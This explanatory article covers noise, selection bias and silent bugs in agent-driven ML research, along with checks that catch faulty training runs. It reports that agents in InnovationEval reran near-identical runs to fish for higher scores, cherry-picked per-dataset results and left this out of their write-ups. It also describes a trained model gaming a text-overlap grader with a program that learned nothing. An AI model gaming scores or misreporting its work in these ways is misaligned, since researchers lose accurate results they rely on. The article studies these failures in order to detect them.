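The search starts with a batch of new ideas. In each later batch, some ideas are variations on earlier ones that beat the baseline, and the rest must differ from a sample of the model's earlier ideas. The share of variations starts at half and grows. Over ten batches, each model produced 500 ideas for post-training and 800 for pre-training.

| Task | Baseline | Best from search | Best human result |
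|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training: validation accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training: time to reach a loss of 3.28 | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result for post-training is the best by a student in a Stanford course that assigned the same task. The human result for pre-training comes from a public leaderboard where people have competed on training speed since 2024.

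Claude-4.5-Sonnet reached 69.4% accuracy early in the search. It found that a simpler loss than GRPO's worked better in this set-up, and then tuned the settings. Most ideas did much worse. The average accuracy of the ideas that ran was between 44% and 49% for every model and type of idea, about the same as the baseline. The search is useful because it can pick the few good ideas out of hundreds, so it depends on the top-ranked ideas being scored correctly.

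### A leak from future tokens

During early development, some programs got a low validation loss by letting the model see the tokens it was supposed to predict. A language model normally predicts every token of a training text in one pass, so its attention layers, which let each position use information from other positions, must hide all later tokens. If a changed attention layer lets position 10 see token 11, the model can copy token 11 instead of predicting it. This lowers the validation loss as well as the training loss, because the program computes both in the same way.

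Si and colleagues saw this several times. They closed the leak by fixing the evaluation settings and adding a function that predicts one token at a time. The model gets tokens 1 to 10 and predicts token 11, then gets tokens 1 to 11 and predicts token 12. It can't copy the token it is predicting, because that token isn't in its input yet. A model that had learned to copy would probably do badly on this test. For post-training, they put the validation code in a separate file that the implementer could not read or change.

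A leaky run would pass all the usual criteria, and selecting for low loss makes leaks much more damaging, even when they are rare. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 runs leak, and that the leak gives them the five lowest losses. Only 0.5% of the runs are leaky, but a search that selects the best five would show the model only leaky runs as examples to combine and improve.

### Reinforcement learning favoured ideas that run

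Si and colleagues also used the scores to train a model, Qwen3-30B, to propose better ideas. The reward was validation accuracy for a post-training idea, 1 divided by validation loss for a pre-training idea, and 0 for any idea that failed to run. For each update, the model proposed 256 post-training ideas or 128 pre-training ideas, and the system ran them all.

The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 in post-training and from 0.194 to 0.246 in pre-training, but the highest reward in each batch fluctuated without a clear trend. In pre-training, the model increasingly proposed two simple ideas, which were swapping one standard normalization layer for another and averaging the weights of several checkpoints. Together they made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first batch and 119 of 128 near the end.

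The reward explains much of this. The pre-training baseline, with a loss of 3.255, would earn 0.307. The best program from the whole search, with a loss of 3.141, would earn 0.318, only about 4% more. A crash earns nothing, so an idea as good as the best one but with a 5% chance of crashing would earn 0.302 on average, less than a change that did nothing and always ran. In post-training, the gap between good and ordinary results was wider, so an idea that reached 69.4% could crash up to 31% of the time before it earned less than the baseline on average.

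Si and colleagues describe the rise in the average pre-training reward as a fall in average validation loss from 5.150 to 4.066. These numbers match 1 divided by the average reward, which includes zeros for failed runs, so they are not the average loss of the models that finished training. The reward would have risen just as much if every finished run had matched the baseline and the share of runs that finished had grown from 63% to 80%.

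The model's reasoning before each answer also got shorter. Ideas that followed longer reasoning ran less often, probably because they were more complicated. A bonus for longer output stopped the reasoning from shrinking, but the total reward no longer rose. A penalty for repeating earlier ideas kept the ideas varied without clearly improving the results. All of this can happen without any false passes, and the two favourite ideas may well have been coded correctly every time.

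### Run time and partial credit

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write programs for 12 Kaggle competitions. They found that the time a program takes affects what the model learns. Many training systems run programs in parallel and update the model as results arrive. If the model writes program x with probability π(x), and the program takes time Δt, the number of results from x in a period T is roughly

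π(x)·T/Δt.

Suppose the model is equally likely to write a program that takes one minute and one that takes 20 minutes. In the same period, the fast program returns 20 times as many results and has 20 times as much influence on the updates. Slow programs are also more likely to hit the time limit. In a text-classification task, the model ended up writing only logistic regressions that ran in under a second, although slower methods scored higher.

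Yang and colleagues corrected this by multiplying each update by the program's run time, which cancels the Δt in the formula. The model then also found gradient boosting, a slower method that scored 0.67, compared with 0.62 for logistic regression. Across the tasks, the correction improved the best solutions by an average of 3.85%. Programs still became faster during training, partly because many of the good programs were fast.

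The second problem was that a program would earn the same reward whether it failed while loading its data or while saving its predictions, which gives a weak model little to learn from. Yang and colleagues therefore gave partial credit. They had a frozen copy of the original model insert print statements after steps such as loading the data and training the model. A program that failed earned −10, plus 0.1 for each of these messages it printed, up to seven. A valid submission earned its score, usually between −1 and 1.

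A program could get partial credit by printing "loaded data" without loading anything. Using a frozen model to insert the messages makes this harder, and the reward scale limits the gain from cheating. Faking all seven messages raises the reward from −10 to −9.3, while even a poor valid submission usually earns about −1. Partial credit improved the best solutions by about 22%, and without it, training more often failed to produce any valid submission.

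This scale also penalizes crashes heavily. Going from 0.62 to 0.67 raises the reward by 0.05, but a crash lowers it by about 10. A better method that crashed half a percentage point more often would get no more reward on average than the simpler one.

A valid submission doesn't have to involve machine learning. One task was to pick out the words in a tweet that express its sentiment, and the grader measured how much the chosen words overlapped with the right ones. The model learned to write a program that trained nothing and instead used the overlap formula to choose the single word in each test tweet that overlapped most with the whole tweet. Every word in a tweet ties on this measure, so the program as printed in the paper returns the first word. Requiring a falling training loss or a weights file would have caught this program.

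After training, the small model beat Claude-3.5-Sonnet, which used the AIDE system, on 8 of the 12 tasks. Yang and colleagues used the same grader for the rewards and the final scores, and each final score is the best of 128 programs, so some of the lead probably comes from selection. Selection is unlikely to explain all of the lead, since the model cut the error on one task from 0.436 to 0.124.

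### The best of 50 equal runs

Selection exaggerates results even when every run is correct. Suppose 50 programs are equally good, and their scores differ only by normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The expected value of the highest of n such scores lies above the average by σ times

∫ x·n·φ(x)·Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The factor Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that the other n − 1 scores are all lower than x.

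| Equal runs | Expected lead of the best over the average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 50 | 2.25σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 500 | 3.04σ |

A score 2σ above the average would be fairly strong evidence that a program is better if its run was chosen in advance. But among 50 runs of equally good programs, at least one scores that high 68% of the time.

Selecting the best of many runs can inflate a score by several percentage points through noise alone. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at software tasks. When they repeated the whole benchmark with the same agent, the scores had standard deviations of more than 1.5 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 50 identical agents would look about 3.4 points better than average. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that published improvements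 of 2 to 3 points may be noise.

The same arithmetic applies to the results from Si and colleagues. In one test, the best of 50 post-training ideas from the model Qwen3-235B reached 50.2%, against a baseline of 48.0%. The best of 50 baseline runs would be expected to score as high if the standard deviation between runs were about one point. The search's 69.4% is harder to explain by luck, because a gain of 21.4 points in 500 runs would require a standard deviation of about 7 points.

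### Loops that keep whatever scores better

With a noisy score, a loop such as Autoresearch, which keeps a change whenever the validation loss improves, reports progress even if no change has any effect. After k useless changes, there are k + 1 equally good scores including the baseline's, and the newest is the best with probability 1/(k + 1). Over 100 changes, the expected number of "improvements" is

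1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2.

The best score ends up about 2.5σ better than the true level, and the program contains about four changes that do nothing.

A lucky record also blocks real progress. If the loop compares every new score with a record that is 2.5σ too good, a change that truly improves the score by 1σ passes only 7% of the time. Rerunning the current best program for each comparison raises this to 76%, but it doubles the compute and lets half of the useless changes pass.

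*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) used existing records of automated experiments to examine how agents acted on their results. In eight attempts to speed up the training of a small language model, agents ran 310 experiments with a logged result. Of the results that agents judged to be improvements, only 16% truly beat the best so far, but agents built on 91%. They also built on 20% of the results that they judged not to be improvements.

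In a second set of tasks, optimizing chip designs, 29% of the supposed improvements were real. The agents' verdicts had less effect on later work there, since agents built on 52% of the supposed improvements and 60% of the results they considered no improvement. Building on a result that isn't the best so far can be sensible, because it may contain a useful part. But in the training task, the agents evidently based most of their later work on their own mistaken verdicts.

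### Rerunning until the score goes up

An agent can deliberately exploit noise in its score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Each had to invent a post-training method as good as SDPO, a recently published technique that neither had seen.

Both agents struggled and began repeating nearly identical training runs. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye leave open how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

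*Beyond fabrication* reports that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset separately, which inflates a score more than choosing one best run. Suppose an agent makes ten equally good runs and tests each on four datasets, with independent noise of standard deviation σ on every score. A run's average over the four datasets has noise of σ/2, so the best run's average is expected to be 0.77σ too high. If the agent instead takes the highest score on each dataset, the average is expected to be 1.54σ too high, and the four scores may come from four different models.

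Fable 5's method gave no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. The part of its method that followed the task's rules achieved 15% at similar training times. The individual runs may all have been correct. The fault lies in how the agent chose among them, which a success check that looks at one run at a time cannot detect.

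Selecting runs by score can also reward the faults described earlier, such as silencing an error without fixing it or submitting weights that someone else trained. An agent is more likely to produce one of these faults the more attempts it gets.

### Real improvements and fresh data

Execution feedback does lead to real improvements. The best evidence is a comparison by Si and colleagues on the pre-training task, between their search and asking GPT-5 for the same number of ideas and keeping the best. With 160 and 240 ideas, the search found clearly better programs. Both methods kept the best of equally many runs, so luck helped them equally, and the search's lead must come mainly from what the model learned from earlier results. They tested this with only one model and one task.

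Si and colleagues also reran the best pre-training program on different hardware, where it reached the target loss in 19.7 minutes. A new run removes the luck of the first one, but the program could still have an advantage specific to the validation text used in the search. They did not test whether their ideas work on other datasets or with larger models.

A larger share of a selected gain is real when the programs truly differ more. Suppose the true effects of 50 changes are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ, and the noise in each score has standard deviation σ. On average, a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the winner's apparent gain is real.

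| True differences between changes | Apparent gain of the best of 50 | Real gain, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25σ | 0 |
| τ = 0.5σ | 2.51σ | 0.50σ |
| τ = σ | 3.18σ | 1.59σ |
| τ = 2σ | 5.03σ | 4.02σ |

In the second row, picking the winner is still worthwhile because it is better than the average change by τ. But publishing the apparent gain would overstate the true gain fivefold. Retesting the winner with new random seeds, on data not used in the selection, gives an estimate without this bias.

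Tests on new data often shrink the gain. In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, a study of small coding agents, three modified agents each came first in an initial screening. On new tasks, *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) measured changes of −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 percentage points for them. The 4.10-point gain was large compared with the noise between runs, but it wasn't consistent enough across code repositories to count as an improvement. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), agents tuned a program on one year's data, and their gains were two thirds smaller on data from a later year. The gain that remained suggests that the agents had found a real improvement, though the later year may also have been harder.

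Confirming a result requires extra runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* estimates that detecting the benefit of one model upgrade would take about 21 runs of each version, and distinguishing between the agents it compared would take roughly 39 to 113. *Athanor* (2026), which describes agents that carried out a long post-training project, reports averages over several random seeds because single evaluations tended to give scores that were too high.

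Fresh data also gets used up. If a system tests 50 candidates on the confirmation data and keeps the best, that data has become part of the search, and the winner's lead is inflated again. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* reports that its pool of validated tasks is almost used up.

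## Checks that catch more faults

Checks that catch more faults than the usual ones (exit status, a falling loss and a weights file) take anywhere from a second to several full training runs. This section compares them using a faulty program that loads 1,000 retinal photographs and their grades, trains on 800 pairs and tests on the other 200. The five grades are equally common. Before splitting the data, the program shuffles the photographs and the grades separately, so only about one photograph in five still has the right grade, by chance. The run still passes the usual checks because the network can memorise the 800 training grades.

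### Tests that take seconds

The quickest test is to compute the loss before the first update. If the network starts with equal probabilities for all C classes, as in the digit example, the loss should be ln C, or 1.61 for five classes. Some programs instead start the network at probabilities that match the class frequencies, in which case the loss should start below ln C if the classes are unbalanced.

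Real networks usually start slightly higher because their outputs aren't exactly equal. If the outputs vary randomly with a small standard deviation s before the network turns them into probabilities, the expected loss is about

ln C + ½s²(1 − 1/C).

With five classes and s = 0.5, that adds 0.1. A much higher initial loss suggests badly scaled inputs or weights. An initial loss well below ln C is more suspicious, since an untrained network can't do better than guessing. The labels may be leaking into the inputs, or the average may include examples whose loss is always counted as zero.

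A high initial loss isn't always a fault. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, found that standard versions of the image classifiers EfficientNet and MNASNet with ten classes start at a loss of two to six times ln C. The test also doesn't apply to a model that starts with trained weights, because its first loss should match the released model's. The misaligned program passes the test because an untrained network does equally badly on right and wrong grades.

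In the next test, the model trains on a single batch for a hundred or more updates, and the loss should fall almost to zero. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2019), in *TFCheck*, recommend using a few examples per class with regularization turned off. They also recommend repeating the test with regularization on. If the loss still reaches zero, the regularization may not be working.

Trying to fit one batch exposes faults that prevent any learning, such as a learning rate of zero. The misaligned program passes this test too, since a network can memorise 32 wrong grades about as easily as 32 right ones.

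Gwardys built torchtest2, which runs 18 tests on one batch, typically in about a second. It checks, for example, that every weight receives a gradient and that one update changes every weight. Another test replaces the first example in the batch with a copy of the second and checks that the predictions for the other examples stay the same.

To measure what such tests catch, Gwardys put 17 kinds of silent fault into 103 working models. The table includes an alarm only if the same model raised no alarm without the fault. The one-batch test was a loose version that required the loss to drop by 10% in 100 updates.

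| Fault | Caught by fitting one batch | Caught by torchtest2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients become NaN | 98% | 96% |
| The learning rate is zero | 89% | 96% |
| Half of the input never reaches the model | 8% | 96% |
| The optimizer leaves out the last layer | 5% | 96% |
| The model never uses one of its layers | 0% | 96% |
| Examples in a batch affect each other's predictions | 0% | 65% |
| Dropout stays on during testing | 0% | 3% |
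| All 17 kinds | 24% | 78% |

The figure for dropout is low because torchtest2 treats it as a possible choice and usually gives only a warning. When warnings are counted, it caught 73% of those faults.

Gwardys then tested the tool, without further changes, on 191 models of new types. The tool again caught 78% of the faults, while checking whether a model could fit one batch caught 22%. The tool also flagged 11 of the unmodified models, some of them correctly. For example, three language models ignored the setting that marks padding tokens.

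The tool also found a real bug in timm, a popular library of image models. In the GCViT model, the prediction for one image depended on which other images were in the batch. The model cuts each image into windows and gives every window some information about its whole image. For two images with two windows each, the code should supply this information in the image order 1, 1, 2, 2, but it supplied 1, 2, 1, 2. The outputs had an average size of 0.21 and changed by up to 0.01, which is too little to notice in a loss curve.

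### Where real silent faults lie

Injected faults can make a tool look better than it is, because the tool's author chooses them. Gwardys therefore also examined 28 PyTorch problems that other researchers had reproduced from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask for help. Of these, 13 raised an exception, so the exit status would reveal them, and 6 were questions rather than bugs. The other 9 were silent, and only 3 of those could be detected by a tool that tests a model on one batch. Torchtest2 flagged all three.

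The other six faults were in the code around the model. One program never reset its running total of the loss between epochs. If the true averages over three epochs are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, such a program might log 2.0, 3.0 and 3.5. A test for a falling loss would reject the run even though the model is learning.

Another program computed accuracy from arrays with mismatched shapes. If 200 predictions form a column and 200 labels form a row, PyTorch compares every prediction with every label, making 40,000 comparisons. With five balanced grades, the computed accuracy is 20% even if every prediction is right, so a correctly trained model gets a score that looks like random guessing.

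A third program shuffled its inputs and labels independently, as in the retinal example. From a single batch, torchtest2 can't detect that the labels belong to other photographs. Nine silent bugs are too few to estimate precisely how many such faults a model test can detect, but they show why some checks have to cover the whole program.

### Shuffled labels and known baselines

One such check is to shuffle the labels, here the grades, in the original data before the program splits or processes anything, and then run the program unchanged. The network can then learn nothing that carries over to the test photographs, so the test metric should fall to chance. With five balanced grades and 200 test photographs, chance is 20%, with a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8/200), or 2.8 percentage points.

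A score clearly above chance means that the model had access to the test answers, or that the score doesn't come from a proper test. A program that evaluates on its own training data, like the minGPT version described earlier, would still score well because it has memorised the random labels. A program that copies a published number into its results would report the same number as before.

The test also works for a language model if someone shuffles the tokens of the text. A model can then learn little more than how common each token is, which limits how low its loss can go. A model with access to the next token could still copy it and get a much lower loss.

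The labels have to be shuffled before the data is split. Otherwise a photograph in both sets could have a random grade in training and its true grade in the test, and the check would not reveal the overlap. Even shuffling before the split doesn't reveal a photograph that the original data lists twice, because each copy gets its own random grade.

The misaligned program scores about 20% on shuffled labels, as it should, but it also scores about 20% in its normal run, so training on the real grades works no better than training on random ones. This is easy to notice without a second run when the classes are balanced, but when they are unbalanced or the metric is less familiar, the shuffled run is a convenient way to measure chance performance.

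A score at chance could also mean that the task is too hard or the network too weak. To check whether the code is at fault instead, someone can run a method with a known result through the same program. If a standard network normally reaches 80% on these photographs but gets 20% here, the fault is in the shared code, not the new method.

The baseline can expose smaller faults too. Suppose a different loader skips one unreadable photograph, number 501, but keeps its grade. The first 500 pairs are right, but every later photograph gets a grade from the wrong row. The network would probably still beat the shuffled run, but it would fall short of 80%. How large the shortfall must be to suggest a fault depends on how much results vary between runs, as in the makemore example.

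Comparing a model's losses before a training run takes less compute but tests less. In *ATTUNE*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an Amazon system in which a coding agent speeds up language-model training by changing its recipe, the settings that determine how the job runs on its GPUs. They ran four released models on the same text in their software and in the models' original code, and the losses agreed within 1%. This is good evidence that their software computes predictions correctly, but the comparison cannot detect faults in the weight updates.

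Even a full baseline run usually leaves out the new component, so it can't reveal a fault there.

### New seeds and removed components

Repeating a run with new random seeds shows how much of a result could be luck. If two programs each run n times, and their scores have a standard deviation of s across runs, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of s√(2/n). For s = 1 percentage point and three runs each, the standard error is 0.82 points, so a one-point lead could easily be luck.

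When each program has only a few runs, a permutation test is a simple way to judge one program's lead over the other. The test goes through every way of dividing the results into two groups of the original sizes, and the p-value is the fraction of divisions that give a lead at least as large as the real one. Three runs of each program allow 20 divisions, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/20, or 0.05. Five runs of each allow 252, which lowers the limit to about 0.004.

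Runs can differ even with the same seed, because GPUs may add numbers in a different order. Fan and colleagues trained a model for 1,000 updates, twice with a tuned recipe and once with the original. Over the last 100 updates, the losses of the two tuned runs, which were set up identically, differed by 0.93% on average. One tuned run differed from the original by 0.89%, which is within the variation between identical runs.

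Rerunning an experiment with new seeds doesn't reveal a fault that occurs in every run. The misaligned program scores about 20% each time, and such consistent results could seem reassuring. In one real bug that Gwardys lists, all the processes that load data use the same NumPy seed, so their random changes to the data can repeat. Choosing another seed changes the values, but they can still repeat across processes.

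An ablation removes the component that supposedly caused the gain and retrains with everything else unchanged. If the gain remains, something else caused it. The test would also expose components that the program never uses, such as some that AIDE wrote in FML-bench.

Fan and colleagues removed parts of their tuning system in this way. They ran each version five times on each of two models and measured how much faster training became.

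| Version | Gain on GLM-4.7-Flash | p | Gain on Nemotron-3-Nano | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 88.0% | | 49.4% | |
| No written guidance for the agent | 66.9% | 0.016 | 42.9% | 0.008 |
| Only 11 settings to change | 18.1% | 0.004 | 48.6% | 0.42 |
| No logs or profiles | 73.4% | 0.24 | 47.5% | 0.14 |

Limiting the agent to 11 settings severely hurt performance on GLM-4.7-Flash, because the most valuable change for that model was not among them. The same limit made almost no difference on the other model, so a removal test on one task can be a poor guide to the next. Removing the logs lowered performance on GLM-4.7-Flash by 14.6 points, but the results varied so much that this could be chance.

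In the misaligned program, removing any component leaves the score at about 20%. Someone who trusts the program would conclude that the component doesn't help, even though the experiment never tested it.

### Rules for a correct run

A rule can catch the misaligned program before training starts. The program stores an identifier with each photograph and each grade, and stops if the two don't match. Such a check uses almost no resources, but someone has to anticipate the fault to write it.

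Other rules check the values computed during a run. TFCheck, for example, warns if the loss reaches zero. In one test program, a changed operator in the loss function drove the loss to zero and then, with further training, below zero. A check that only required the loss to fall would have accepted this run.

General thresholds can also reject correct runs. TFCheck checks that the average size of an update is between 0.0001 and 0.1 times the average size of the weights. If someone fine-tunes a language model with Adam at a learning rate of 0.000001, and the weights average 0.02 in size, the ratio is about 0.00005, so the run would fail this check even if it were correct.

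*DeepLocalize* (Wardat, Le and Rajan, 2021) monitored training in 40 faulty programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub and flagged 34. Keras has built-in rules that stop training when the loss becomes NaN or when loss or accuracy stops improving, and the best of these flagged 32. Simple rules did well here, probably because people tend to ask for help with networks that visibly fail to learn. The main advantage of *DeepLocalize* was that it located the fault in 21 programs, while the Keras rules located none.

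*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes TrainCheck, a University of Michigan tool that automatically derives rules from correct example programs, such as tutorials. It records which library functions these programs call and how their variables change, turns the regularities into rules, and checks new runs against them during training.

Correct PyTorch programs clear the gradient between updates, because PyTorch adds each new gradient to the old one until the program calls `zero_grad`. A program that never calls it updates the weights with the sum of all gradients so far, though the loss may still fall for a while.

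During the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, weights that should have matched across GPUs drifted apart while the loss curve looked healthy. According to Jiang and colleagues, the developers took ten days to notice and four more to find and fix the cause. A rule that the copies must stay equal would have exposed the fault as soon as they differed.

The Michigan team reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them, each within a single pass through the training loop. It also found six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries. Gwardys reviewed the 18 of the 20 errors that are public and judged that a test on one batch could catch only 3. Most of the others involved several GPUs, the compiler, the data pipeline or the training framework.

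TrainCheck can only learn rules that its examples follow. It could also flag a new method that breaks one of those rules for a good reason. The misaligned program would probably pass, since it calls the usual functions and its data has the right shape.

### Comparing one update with a reference

Rules describe what correct programs have in common, whereas a reference gives the values that this particular program should produce. TTrace, which Jiang and colleagues at New York University and Amazon built, found the Megatron-LM embedding bug described earlier by comparing such values. It works in four steps:

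1. Start a program that uses several GPUs and a trusted single-GPU version with the same weights and the same data.
2. Run both for one update and record the inputs and outputs of each part of the network, the gradients, and the weights after the update.
3. Put the pieces from the different GPUs back together, so that each array has a counterpart in the trusted version.
4. Compute ‖A − B‖/‖A‖ for each pair, where A is the trusted array and B the one under test, and flag the pair if the result exceeds a threshold.

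Correct programs also differ slightly because of rounding, and the differences can grow from layer to layer. TTrace therefore sets the thresholds by running the trusted version twice, the second time with inputs changed by about the size of a rounding error. The change in each array shows how much difference to expect without a bug. In two examples that Jiang and colleagues plotted, errors in correct programs stayed near the size of a rounding error, while bugs caused errors about 100 times that size.

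An early error also affects everything computed from it. To find the source, TTrace can overwrite the input of every part with the same values in both programs, so only the faulty part gives a different output.

TTrace detected all 11 known silent bugs that the team had reproduced in Megatron-LM and a companion library. It also found three new ones, which NVIDIA confirmed. One of the known bugs left weights unchanged when they should have been updated. TTrace can detect this because it also compares the weights after the update. Plumbline's comparison of gradients, described earlier, uses the same idea.

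The misaligned program would pass, because TTrace gives both versions the same data. If a photograph has the wrong grade, both versions are trained on the same wrong grade.

### A gate for changed settings

In Fan and colleagues' system, an agent repeatedly changes the training recipe, and some changes that speed up training also alter what the model learns. Before each run, a gate outside the agent's control checks the new settings against a list of changes known to alter training. After the run, the gate rejects it if the loss at the first update differs from the original recipe's by more than 5%, or if the run logged an infinite loss or NaN.

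The first loss is computed from the same weights and batch, before any update, so it should hardly change between runs. Harmless changes moved it by less than 2%.

Fan and colleagues tested the gate on runs whose correct verdict they knew. They counted most faults once for each model tested, so there were fewer distinct kinds of fault than cases.

| Runs | Distinct kinds of fault | Correct verdicts |
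|---|---|---|
| Legitimate changes and repeats | | 460 of 460 |
| Faulty settings | 9 | 29 of 29 |
| Code faults in the forward pass, which computes the predictions and loss | 2 | 5 of 5 |
| Code faults in the update step | 4 | 0 of 9 |

The gate refuses any setting on its list, so its perfect score on faulty settings is little evidence that it would catch new faults. Of the 29 cases, 19 were the same fault, an uneven division of the model between GPUs, which was added to the list only after agents had tried it. That fault more than tripled the first loss, so the loss comparison could have caught it too. The list mattered more for settings such as a tenfold learning rate, which left the first loss almost unchanged.

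The gate missed the update faults because it measures the loss before the update happens. In five of the nine cases, the program failed to combine part of the gradient across GPUs, and the first loss didn't change. Another fault shifted the loss mask by one token and raised the loss by 2.0%, about as much as the largest harmless change did.

Looking at later losses didn't help. The second loss was nearly as uninformative as the first because the learning rate was still tiny. After that, the losses varied too much between runs. On GLM-4.7-Flash, runs of the same recipe differed by up to 16.5% at the fourth update. Fan and colleagues also tried NVIDIA's check for comparing whole loss curves, but it rejected 151 of the 702 ordered pairs among 27 runs of one recipe, so they only report its result. Catching the update faults would require something like TTrace's comparison of gradients and updated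 weights.

In one of the forward-pass faults, the program compared each prediction with the label one token away from the right one, and the first loss rose by between 190% and 872%. This misalignment is far easier to detect here than in the retinal example because the language models started from trained weights.

With a trained classifier, the same idea can expose the misaligned retinal program in seconds. Suppose the classifier always assigns probability 0.9 to the right grade and 0.025 to each of the other four. Its average loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 on correct pairs and about 3.0 on the shuffled pairs, where four in five grades are wrong.

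### A second implementation

A check that takes more work is to write the whole training program twice and compare the results throughout training. Tran and Dang (2026) did this in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on 168,574 medical exam questions and answers. One version used PyTorch, and the other used numbat, a framework that is written in the programming language Zig and shares no code with PyTorch.

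They compared the two versions at four levels:

- the arithmetic, including the loss before training
- the weights after loading, one by one
- the exact tokens that each version produces from the same text
- the loss on held-out text at 42 points during training

A disagreement at one level can explain disagreements further down the list, so checking the levels in order makes a fault easier to locate. Before training, the two losses agreed to six decimal places. During training, they differed by 0.134% on average and by at most 0.316%.

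Tran and Dang read the remaining difference as unbiased because its sign changed 12 times in 42 comparisons. But independent random signs would have changed about 20 times, and numbat's loss was lower by 0.078% on average. Successive losses in one run aren't independent, so this doesn't prove a bias, but one run of each version isn't enough to rule out a very small one.

The comparisons exposed 17 faults that testing a single version had missed. Five of them caused outright failures, such as running out of memory. The most damaging fault was in the text formatting and changed the held-out loss by 0.15, about 500 times as much as the arithmetic faults did. A team that checked only the mathematical operations would have missed it.

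Tran and Dang also controlled numbat from six programming languages. All six used the same arithmetic, so their agreement is not further evidence that the arithmetic is right. But using several languages exposed four faults in how programs manage memory and parallel work.

Someone has to write the second version, and the training runs would have taken about 80 hours one after another, even for this small model. Comparing the exact inputs and labels immediately reveals a shuffling error in only one version, but it can miss a mistake that both share. For example, the versions will agree perfectly if both read a file in which the grades are already in the wrong order. An agent that writes both versions may well misread the plan the same way twice.

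### When the method is new

TrainCheck needs correct programs to learn from, TTrace needs a trusted implementation, and the baseline test needs a known result. A new method has no reference of its own, but usually only a small part of its program is new. Suppose the method adds a term R to the usual loss:

total loss = cross-entropy + λR.

With λ = 0, the program should match the baseline to within the noise floor. If it does, the data loading, updates and evaluation are probably right, but this run doesn't test R.

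Someone can test R separately by working out its value by hand for a few small inputs. A gradient test compares the gradient from the code with the numerical estimate

[L(w + h) − L(w − h)]/(2h)

for a small h. For L = w² at w = 3, the estimate is 6, so code that returns 3 has lost a factor of 2. Torchtest2 offers the gradient test as an option.

The gradient test only shows that the gradient matches the loss in the code. If R should penalise the difference between two predictions but the code uses their sum, the gradient can still be correct for that loss.

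Controls can help show whether the idea itself causes the gain. Besides removing the component, a researcher can replace it with a version that has the same size and uses the same amount of computation but can't work as described, for instance because it receives random numbers instead of the intended signal. If the gain remains, it probably came from the extra weights or computation.

Someone still has to compare the code with the description of the method. For example, a review of Gwardys's tool, torchtest2, found three faults that its benchmark had missed because none of the benchmark's models triggered them, and two later reviews found more. One of the first three was that the tool didn't copy certain inputs before testing, so a model could change the user's data.

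Adding checks takes more computing time and also causes more correct runs to be rejected. If ten independent checks each reject 2% of correct runs, together they reject about 18%. A research system can run the quick checks every time and reserve the slower ones for results that will be published or built on. Estimating how many faulty runs still pass requires auditing a sample.

| Check | Typical cost | Main blind spots | Misaligned retinal program |
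|---|---|---|---|
| Loss before training | Seconds | Gradients, updates, wrongly paired data | Passes |
| Fitting one batch | Seconds to minutes | Any fault that still lets the network memorise | Passes |
| Torchtest2 | About a second for small models | Data loading, metrics, the training loop | Passes |
| Matching identifiers | Almost nothing | Every other kind of fault | Caught |
| TrainCheck | Recording correct programs, then monitoring the run | Faults that break no learned rule | Probably passes |
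| TTrace | One update of two programs | Data, and mistakes that the reference shares | Passes |
| First loss against a trusted run, from trained weights | One batch | Updates, small changes in the loss | Caught |
| Shuffled labels | One more training run | Faults that weaken learning without leaking answers | Caught if someone compares it with the normal run |
| Known baseline | One or more training runs | The new component, effects within the noise | Caught |
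| New seeds | Several training runs | Faults that occur in every run | Passes |
| Removing a component | Several training runs per component | Whether the component matches its description | No effect, which is easy to misread |
| Second implementation | Writing it, plus full training runs | Mistakes that both versions share | Caught if only one version has the fault |
| Code review | A reader's time | Faults in libraries, details the reader overlooks | Caught if the reader notices the two shuffles |
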